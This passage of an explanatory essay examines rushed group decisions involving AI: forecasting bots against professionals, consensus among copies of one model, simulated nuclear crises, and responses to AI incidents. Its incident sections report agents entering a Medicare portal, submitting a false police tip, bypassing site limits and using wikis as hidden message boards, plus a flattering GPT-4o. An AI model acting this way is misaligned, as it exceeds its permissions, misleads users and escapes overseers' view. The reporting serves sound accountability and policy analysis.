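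The study also tested only the last link in Janis's causal chain, from defective procedure to bad outcome. It did not measure whether closeness, stress or insulation had produced the defects. Careful procedure probably improves the odds of a good outcome in a crisis, and a leader who pushes a view probably narrows the discussion. The claim that friendship within the group causes the defects has little support, and need for closure can explain pressure to agree even without friendship.

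Only a handful of cases offer evidence on insulation, and they suggest that its effect depends on whom it shuts out. In Washington, the decision-maker sat in on most of the argument. The officials who could have stopped the Challenger launch were not part of the private discussion in Utah or the telephone call, and did not hear about either.

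## AI systems as fast forecasters and as group members

Kennedy's advisers took days to move away from an air strike. Forecasting programs built on large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots, can search the news and give a probability within an hour or two. If they are as accurate on some questions as people who take days, a group in a hurry may not have to trade accuracy for speed on those questions.

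### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has been testing these programs, or bots, against professional forecasters since 2024. It picks ten professionals for their record on the site, and it picks the ten best bots by their scores on questions that the professionals do not answer. It combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and then scores the bots on each question:

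score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are those the teams gave to the outcome that occurred. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. To illustrate the scale, the last column gives the other team's probability that would produce each score if the professionals had called the outcome 70% likely.

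| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if the professionals said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual forecasters are still people, but only four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

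In the spring, bots had 90 minutes to answer each question and professionals had three days. A year earlier, according to Metaculus, bots had two hours and professionals had two days, so the bots caught up while they had less time and the professionals had more. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of the professionals' three days, so they had the latest news, which a professional who forecast on the first day and never returned would have missed.

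Nobody has given the professionals a 90-minute limit, so the tournament doesn't show how much accuracy people lose by hurrying. In the spring, Metaculus ran eight models at two settings, one of which allowed more reasoning before answering, and all eight did better with more reasoning. The results in 2025 had been mixed, and OpenAI's o3 model did worse with more reasoning. Bots may therefore also gain from extra time, but they can use it and still finish within the 90 minutes.

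### Whether the comparison is fair

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. This was earlier than some people had expected. Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) had found the best models well behind experts on questions from 2024, and a simple trend line in the paper projected that they would catch up before May 2027.

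Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from superforecasters who worked largely alone and updated little, although teams usually do better. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable as the human forecasts age. Neither objection applies to the Metaculus tournaments, where the professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same week and could read and discuss one another's forecasts.

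Good Judgment has a better argument about copying. In earlier research by the institute, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown. A bot that repeats the market price will be as accurate as the market but adds nothing to it. This is still useful to someone who hasn't seen the price, but there is usually no market price to copy when a group is judging a secret weapons programme or an unexplained engine failure.

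Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so fast AI forecasts would be a large gain. But groups that must act face harder questions than those in most tournaments. A launch team, for example, wants to know what will happen if it launches and what will happen if it waits. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

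Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about the effect of a decision. For example, engineers postpone the launches that worry them, so postponed rockets may fail more often than rockets that fly on schedule, even if postponing them does no harm. To estimate the effect of the delay itself, a forecaster has to hold the other circumstances fixed. AI systems could work through many more combinations of circumstances than people have time for, but no study has measured how well this works.

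According to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one in September. Because people and bots erred in the same direction, their agreement on such questions is no reassurance that they are right.

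### Counting copies of one model

Running a bot again costs little, so a group could collect a hundred forecasts instead of one. But in the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten. Weak bots probably explain much of that gap. Adding good bots also soon stopped helping. In the spring, the best bot scored −4.51 alone, while teams of two to ten bots all scored about −2.

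One reason may be that many bots run on very similar models. Metaculus surveyed the bot builders after the spring tournament, and the ten best-placed respondents had all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Nine had used GPT-5.4. Models with the same training tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, so their errors are correlated.

The formula for averaging correlated errors shows how little such a crowd is worth. If *n* forecasts are equally good and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of *m* independent forecasts, where

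m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If copies of one model have errors that correlate at 0.8, a hundred copies are worth about 1.25 independent forecasters, and a million copies are worth no more. A group that counts a hundred matching answers from these copies as a hundred independent votes will be much too confident.

Averaging several answers from the same model removes some error because the answers vary randomly between runs, so Lu averaged five from each model. Combining different models can remove more. The spring tournament's best open-source bot, which finished eleventh, combined several models and included Grok because Grok's forecasts correlated less with the other models' forecasts.

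### Models that deliberate

Copies of a model can also exchange messages as a group, much as a jury deliberates. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares such discussions with those of people who worked on the Wason card task in small online groups. In a typical version of the task, participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and must say which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4.

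For each of 100 human groups, Shao created a matching group of agents, all copies of one DeepSeek model. Each agent played one participant and started from the answer that person had given before the discussion, because the model on its own solves the puzzle far more often than people do. In each round, the agents spoke or passed, and they could not see what the people had said. Shao ran every group in a chat mode and in a reasoning mode, which generates longer reasoning before each answer.

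About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and the share of human groups that agreed completely ranges from 24% to 57% depending on how one counts them. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone posted, although Shao adopted it only after seeing the results. The planned comparison, using all 100 groups, gave even larger gaps.

| | People | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
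| Full agreement, 45 groups where everyone spoke | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| Agreed on the right answer, all groups | 11.0% | 54.0% | 84.0% |
| Agreed on a wrong answer, all groups | 13.0% | 32.0% | 12.0% |
| Disguised puzzle: agreed on the right answer | not tested | 36.7% | 24.7% |
| Disguised puzzle: agreed on a wrong answer | not tested | 43.3% | 74.0% |

In the disguised puzzle, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" and kept the logic the same. The reasoning groups still agreed almost every time. Their unanimous answers were right about seven times in eight on the familiar puzzle but only a quarter of the time on the disguised one. Someone who saw only the votes could not have told the two cases apart.

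Isolating the agents did not make them independent either. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another on the familiar puzzle, full agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of that agreement had come from discussion. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, even though the agents had started from different people's answers. Much of this may be because the model knew the solution, but agents using a model that has learned a mistake could agree on it in the same way.

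The study covers one puzzle and mainly one model, though groups of a second model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed too often. The agents were imitating ordinary people and might behave differently if asked to find the best answer together. All of them saw the same four cards, so the experiment doesn't test how models would handle a hidden profile.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

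Nine of the 21 games had no stated deadline, and 12 had a known last turn. GPT-5.2 changed most between the two conditions. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 (a nuclear show of force) without a deadline and 900 (beyond a threat of all-out nuclear attack) with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight games with a deadline. Claude's median was about 850 in both conditions, but it won all six open-ended games against other models and only two of six with a deadline.

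In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back against Gemini for 18 turns. On the nineteenth, it chose a large nuclear attack, which one of the simulation's random accidents turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened.

These deadlines probably did not affect the models as they affect people. They limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to compute each move, so the models did not face the shortage of thinking time that hurried groups do. But a side that is losing on the last turn has no later chance to recover, which makes a desperate move more attractive. The voters in Bannikova and colleagues' voting model also changed their choices as rounds ran out, although that model did not include stress.

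Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as the threatened collapse of a regime, so the scenarios may explain some of the difference. But he thinks the deadlines were the main cause, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. With only 21 games, the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, GPT-5.2's restraint without a deadline was a poor guide to its choices with one, so a group that tests an AI adviser in a relaxed exercise could be misled about how it will behave in a crisis.

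No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, with or without a deadline. A group that asked these models for options might therefore get few suggestions for backing down. Kennedy's advisers, by contrast, spent much of their week arguing over how to avoid an attack.

### One persuasive adviser

An AI adviser can also sway a group by arguing well. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading someone to donate is different from persuading a committee of specialists, who may know enough to object. But a persuasive argument can support a wrong answer, and a tired group near a deadline has little time to look for the flaw.

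An adviser can make every member of a group more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. Suppose five people estimate a quantity with independent errors, and each is typically off by 20. Their average is typically off by 8.9. They then consult the same AI adviser, which is also typically off by 20, and each moves their estimate halfway towards the adviser's. Each person's typical error falls to 14.1, but the typical error of their average rises to 11.0 because all five now share the adviser's error. Here the adviser improves the group's average only if its own typical error is below about 15.5.

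Isolation makes the mistake harder to catch. If the members consult the same adviser separately before they meet, they may take their agreement as independent confirmation, as the CIA's analysts did when Army experts who had heard mostly the CIA's side agreed with them about the aluminium tubes. A closed group also lacks outsiders who have not used the same system and could challenge the members' shared view.

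Checking the adviser's reasoning also takes time. The models in Payne's simulation generated about 780,000 words of reasoning, or roughly 37,000 per game. At 250 words a minute, one game's reasoning would take about two and a half hours to read. A group with an hour to decide would probably read only the conclusion, as many readers of the Iraq estimate reportedly did.

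## Deciding what to do after an AI incident

AI systems can also cause the emergencies that groups have to judge. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or acts outside its permissions. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. That count predates today's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own by using websites and other software. Several incidents in 2026 involved agents that did things nobody had asked them to do.

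People responding to an incident have four decisions to make, roughly in this order:

| Decision | Who has the facts | How soon they need an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Staff who read the system's logs and alerts, and users or outsiders who notice something odd | Minutes, if the system is still acting |
| How bad is it? | The developer, which knows what the system did, and the people affected, who know what that put at risk | Hours for a rough answer, weeks for a full one |
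| Contain it or keep it running? | Engineers, who know what they can switch off, and customers, who know what depends on it | Minutes to hours, often before anyone knows the cause |
| Whom to tell? | Managers and lawyers, who know the company's duties, and the people affected, who know what they could do with a warning | Hours if a warning could still limit the harm, otherwise days |

The times are rules of thumb, as no study seems to have measured how much accuracy responders lose by answering sooner.

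Checking whether an alarm about an AI agent is real takes time, and any damage may continue meanwhile. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's responders must pause the agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so running out of time leads to a pause. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the engineers who wanted to stop had to prove that the booster would fail. OpenAI's rule could still fail if nearly all the alarms are false, because responders may get used to dismissing them, much as NASA got used to O-ring damage.

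Judging how bad an incident is resembles a hidden-profile task, because the developer and the victim each have facts that the other lacks. A developer can see that its agent opened a file, but may not know whether the file was a public price list or somebody's medical history.

Brennen writes that finding the cause of a failure in an AI system can take weeks. She therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, so that people know what to do with it in the meantime. Her list of topics for a response policy also includes whether to watch a faulty system to learn more (surveillance) or stop it at once (interdiction). Watching may reveal the cause, but the harm may grow in the meantime.

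### Five days with a flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the model. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease, and it decided to launch.

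The testers were in much the same position as Boisjoly, who could not quantify the danger of cold O-rings when NASA asked him to. Groups usually trust a number over a feeling, even if the number measures the wrong thing.

The favourable numbers from the user trial also could not have been much of a check on the training. OpenAI had trained the update using a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably favoured agreeable answers. Its user trials rely on similar ratings, so a model that had learned to please users should do well in them.

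After the launch, OpenAI's staff acted fairly quickly:

- **Thursday, April 24, to Friday, April 25:** They released the update to all users.
- **Saturday and Sunday:** They watched how people used it and read the feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted.
- **Late Sunday night:** They changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm.
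- **Monday, April 28:** They began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI returned to an earlier version of the model before it knew why the newer one had become so flattering. On May 2 it still had only an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Acting without an explanation was easy here because the company still had the earlier version and users lost little by going back to it.

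The mistake was the decision to launch, and time pressure doesn't seem to explain it. In its account, OpenAI mentions no deadline and blames how it weighed the different kinds of evidence. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when other measures look good.

### From a breach in June to an email in September

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds some dates from the Guardian's reporting. All dates are in Australian time.

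- **June 19:** The agent, which OpenAI was running internally without the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending. It got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- **August 12:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review of billions of past training and testing runs.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
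- **September 11:** The agency's staff, who checked that inbox once a day, read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **September 15:** The agency confirmed that the portal had a security flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency.
- **September 19:** The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- **September 22:** Services Australia contacted OpenAI for details for the first time, although OpenAI had offered a briefing in its original email.

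OpenAI took about 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell the agency. The agency then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

The 54 days are the easiest part to excuse, because a search through billions of runs produces many false leads. A screening program that wrongly flags only one run in a million would give investigators a thousand false alarms for every billion runs. But the investigators would have had far less to search if OpenAI had been screening the agents while they ran.

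OpenAI chose to wait the 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the company's explanation, OpenAI wanted to finish investigating so it could give the affected agencies a detailed account, and now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Early findings can be wrong and cause needless alarm, but the portal still had its flaw during those weeks, and the agency could not repair a flaw it did not know about. With earlier notice, the agency could also have searched its own records while OpenAI was searching the company's.

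The government caused some of the remaining delay. Nobody had agreed beforehand whom an AI company should call in such a case, so the report arrived in the same inbox as tips from the public.

Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He called the delay utterly unacceptable. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Both men objected more to the delay than to the damage. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

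### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

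Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what its model had done. Anthropic therefore told the police less than three weeks after finding out.

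The spam filter prevented any harm, but it also left the police with no reason to look into the tip. If a detective had received it, the police might have asked where it came from and found out in July. A harmless incident can stay hidden longer than a harmful one because nobody complains, and the next incident of the same kind may cause harm.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers similar cases in which its models worked around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites when they should not have. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their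 systems, but it notified every US government agency concerned and briefed the White House.

Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This was a much broader measure than stopping the one task that had produced the false tip. It means nobody has to work out first which tests are dangerous, but offline tests reveal less about how a model would behave on real websites, which is part of their purpose. For internal tests that drawback is fairly small, and it affects the company itself. A developer that cut off its customers' agents in the same way could disrupt thousands of businesses.

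### Slow responses

In the 2026 cases, people lost far more time before anyone started to decide than a hurried decision could have saved:

| Incident | Start to discovery | Discovery to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | About 54 days | 29 days |
| False police tip | More than two months | Less than three weeks |

OpenAI's staff recognised the fault in GPT-4o in about three days, while millions of people were using it and could complain. In the other two cases, nobody was watching the agents closely enough to notice the faults.

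Sometimes outsiders find an incident first. Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German site. On September 5, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had been using wikis, websites that anyone can edit, as message boards. It then said that it needed to be more open about such incidents (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

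Like other case studies, these are not a representative sample. Long delays attract attention because the delay becomes part of the story, while the news may miss a team that stops a problem in ten minutes or one that panics and switches off a working system. The cases are good evidence that slow detection and disclosure happen at leading companies, but we can't tell from them how common hasty mistakes are.

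### Deciding whether to warn the police

Sometimes the developer knows about a danger before any harm happens. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whose account its systems had flagged, but it did not alert the police. On February 10, 2026, that user killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to authorities cited by Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The Next Web (2026) notes that no Canadian law requires AI companies to report threats they identify, and that OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for reporting and set up contact with the national police.

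The company had already judged the account bad enough to close, but deciding whether to tell anyone was harder than it looks in hindsight. Suppose that reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts, of which ten belong to people who would go on to attack someone. If the reviewers report nine of those ten and also, wrongly, 5% of the rest, the police receive about 509 reports, only nine of which concern a dangerous person. A lower threshold for reporting catches more attackers, but it also sends the police to more people who were writing a novel or venting their anger.

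The police may hold facts that change the estimated risk, such as an earlier call to the same address. If a company keeps its suspicions to itself, they can't be combined with what the police know. The company can also overestimate what it knows. OpenAI disclosed in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, that the attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

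### Legal deadlines for reporting

Several laws now limit how long a developer may take to decide whom to tell. The time limits start at different moments and apply to different events.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; helps companies show that they meet the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" |
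| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | 2 days for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules until at least December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 15 days otherwise | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

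The EU's definition of high-risk systems includes those that employers use to choose staff and those that control parts of the power supply. The code of practice and the two state laws apply to developers of the most capable general models.

If the Medicare breach had fallen under these rules and the clock had started on August 12, the deadline would have been August 15 in New York, August 17 under the code's rule for cybersecurity breaches, and August 27 in California. OpenAI sent its email two weeks after the last of these.

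But the breach would probably not have counted under California's law, which mostly covers deaths, injuries, and events that show or cause a risk of catastrophe. The false police tip would not have counted either. However strict their deadlines, these rules send reports to officials in Brussels, Sacramento or Albany, so none of them would have obliged OpenAI to tell Services Australia.

None of the deadlines helps with slow detection, either. They start when the developer discovers or becomes aware of the incident, or determines that one has occurred, and by then the 54 days had already passed. A developer could even gain time by looking less hard for incidents. If the deadline starts only when a company determines that an incident has occurred, managers who dislike reporting can delay it by keeping the question open. Starting it at the first reasonable suspicion leaves them less room to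 do this.

### What a fixed clock does to a first report

A fixed deadline, such as three days, requires a company to report what it saw in an incident before it can explain it. Without one, the company can always find a reason to investigate a little longer, and Brennen warns that the investigation may take weeks.

The first report will therefore contain more errors and gaps than a report written a month later. That is acceptable if its readers treat it as provisional and later reports correct it. The EU's code provides for updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and for a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

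Readers may not treat it as provisional, though. The wording in the Medicare case became more certain as it passed from one person to the next. In its email, OpenAI wrote that its review had "found no evidence" that the model had accessed patient records. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". Soon afterwards in Canberra, Marles said that no individual's medical data had been accessed. He may well have been right, and nothing has emerged to contradict him, but he mentioned no new evidence for dropping the doubt. Similarly, in 2002 officials removed "we judge" from the public paper on Iraq's weapons.

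A deadline can also distort what a company reports. A company that fears a lawsuit may report only what it is certain of, and on the third day it is certain of very little. One that wants the matter closed may settle on the first plausible cause, and its own investigators may then find it awkward to reopen the question. The best defence is probably a form with separate spaces for what the company observed, what it suspects and what it has not yet checked.

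Nobody seems to have tested these effects on AI incident reports. A regulator could do so by comparing first reports with final ones, noting which statements changed, and counting how often a three-day report was wrong where a fifteen-day report was right.

### Emergency powers and what would trigger them

Reporting laws let developers decide whether to contain their systems, but some American lawmakers want to go further. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes proposals in Congress that range from a pause in the development of advanced AI to a required "kill switch" for turning off advanced systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced a kill-switch bill. The idea has some support in the industry, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. People can already download many models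 and run them on their own computers, where the companies that made them cannot turn them off.

Even where a switch would work, somebody has to decide when to use it, and the cases above show how hard it is to write a good trigger in advance. A trigger based on damage, such as deaths or a blackout, is easy to verify but comes too late to prevent the first harm. It also would not have applied to the Medicare breach or the false tip. A trigger based on behaviour, such as an agent acting outside its permissions, comes earlier but would have applied to both of those minor cases as well as any serious one. Officials with such a power could use it in many cases, but few of those cases would justify it.

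Relying on signs of danger inside the company raises a different problem, because the developer usually sees those signs first and may have the most to lose from a shutdown. If officials have to wait for the developer's report, they can't act until it arrives, which took weeks in the Medicare case. If they act without it, they may be judging a system they don't understand from a few alarming facts.

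A mistaken decision can do harm whether it shuts a model down or leaves it running. An unnecessary shutdown could cut off hospitals, banks and other businesses that rely on the model, and, as with a cancelled launch, nobody may ever learn whether it was unnecessary. An emergency power that expires after a few days unless someone confirms it with new evidence would limit the damage from a mistaken order, though even a few days without the model could seriously disrupt a hospital.

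### What exercises have found

Serious AI incidents are rare, so companies and governments practise for them with tabletop exercises, in which people act out their decisions in an invented emergency. Brennen's firm runs a 60-minute version. In one scenario, officials are relying on a tool for detecting faked videos to judge a video with grave international consequences when a data scientist discovers a bias in the tool. Players must decide what to do with a verdict that may be wrong, which tests the first two decisions better than if the tool had simply stopped working.

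The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies, other federal agencies and foreign partners. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes their aims, which included finding out what information participants would need from one another and how companies would respond to a multistage incident. CISA used the lessons to write a playbook for cooperation, and tested a draft in the second exercise with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. CISA's account reports no results, such as how long participants took to share information or whether the draft made them faster.

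In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation in Washington in which participants played US agencies and foreign governments. They received ambiguous intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that the teams struggled to decide how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate. One participant, Peter Huang, said that there was "no plan, no manual". The institute concluded that current crisis responses may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI emergencies. That is plausible, but the exercise had no measurements to support it, and players will be confused when the designers withhold clear information, however good their plans are.

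AI companies hold rehearsals of their own. In October 2026, Curi reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen the day after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely kind was a cyberattack, which might cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's exercises help it prepare and do not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

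According to Curi, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, whose laws the companies hope to shape after a disaster. That may be a sensible way for a company to prepare for the political consequences, but it does little to show whether staff could recognise an incident, or warn the people it affects, any faster than they did in 2026.

Exercises are weak evidence about how people would decide in a real incident. The players know that nothing is at stake, the organisers usually choose who takes part, and no comparison group does the same exercise under different conditions. The scenarios seldom have a right answer to score against. Most also begin after the incident has been detected, so the players never face the long period before detection, when OpenAI and Anthropic lost most of their time.

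An unannounced exercise would be more informative. Organisers could plant a harmless imitation of an incident in a company's logs, tell only a few senior people, and time how long staff took to find it, judge it and call the right person outside the company. Repeating this with different monitoring tools, or with a named contact for some teams and a public inbox for others, would show which changes save time. Fire services and computer security teams already run similar unannounced drills. But a planted incident could distract staff from a real one, so the organisers would need a way to call it off at once.

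## Rushed decisions about AI by boards, lawmakers and expert panels

Boards, lawmakers and expert panels have more control than incident responders over when they decide, but someone with a stake in the answer often sets their deadline. Four judgments about AI made between 2023 and 2026 show how much these conditions can vary.

| Judgment | Who set the deadline | Who was outside | What the group or its audience missed | What changed later |
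|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, 2023 | The directors | The chief executive, staff and investors | How the staff would react | He returned within five days |
| Negotiators settle the EU AI Act, 2023 | EU institutions, with elections coming | Everyone but the three institutions' negotiators | How late the technical standards would be | Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules |
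| Cryptographers assess Anthropic's results, 2026 | Anthropic, through its publication date | Other cryptographers and the press | Separate, secret findings about other encryption | Nothing so far |
| METR assesses the pace of research at Anthropic, 2026 | An agreed period of access | Readers of the redacted version | Most of the strongest evidence | Anthropic accepted that it had met its own threshold |

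### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

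No outside event forced the directors to act that Friday. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly to Altman. He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

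The directors kept their discussions secret because they expected Altman to interfere if he found out. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, and sent it to the three independent directors as a disappearing email. He testified that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions go away if he had learned of them. Helen Toner, one of the three, said in a 2024 podcast that Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board. The directors therefore told almost nobody except their lawyers. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, learned of the decision the night before the announcement, and Microsoft learned only just before it.

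The directors' fear of warning Altman was reasonable, since he and his allies reversed the decision within days even without advance notice. But the directors could have kept the secret from him and still prepared an explanation for the staff. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Almost any of their managers could have corrected him, but the directors had consulted hardly any of those managers.

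Secrecy also left the evidence largely untested. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. Murati later signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. The directors had also heard complaints from other executives, so their case did not depend on one person, but they never presented it to Altman.

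The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety or finances. According to the summary, the directors had acted on a shortened timeline, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. The investigators concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The original directors clearly misjudged what would follow the dismissal, but outsiders cannot easily judge whether they were wrong about Altman, because OpenAI has not published the full report and the board that commissioned it was formed as part of the deal to bring him back.

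### The last negotiation of the EU AI Act

The European Parliament, the member states and the European Commission negotiated the political agreement on the European Union's AI Act in closed talks. The last round began on the afternoon of Wednesday, December 6, 2023, and its first session lasted about 22 hours. After a break, the negotiators met again on Friday morning and reached a deal shortly before midnight, after a total of roughly 36 hours of talks.

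The deadline was political because Europeans would elect a new Parliament in June 2024, and a law unfinished by then might have waited many months or lost its majority. Spain, then chairing the member states' side, also wanted a deal before its turn ended on December 31, 2023.

The negotiators still had to agree on which uses of AI to ban, when police could use live facial recognition, how large the fines would be, and what duties to place on general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models, and only weeks before the deal France, Germany and Italy had argued for self-regulation instead. The deal placed the heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nobody had strong evidence for that number, but the Act allows the Commission to change it.

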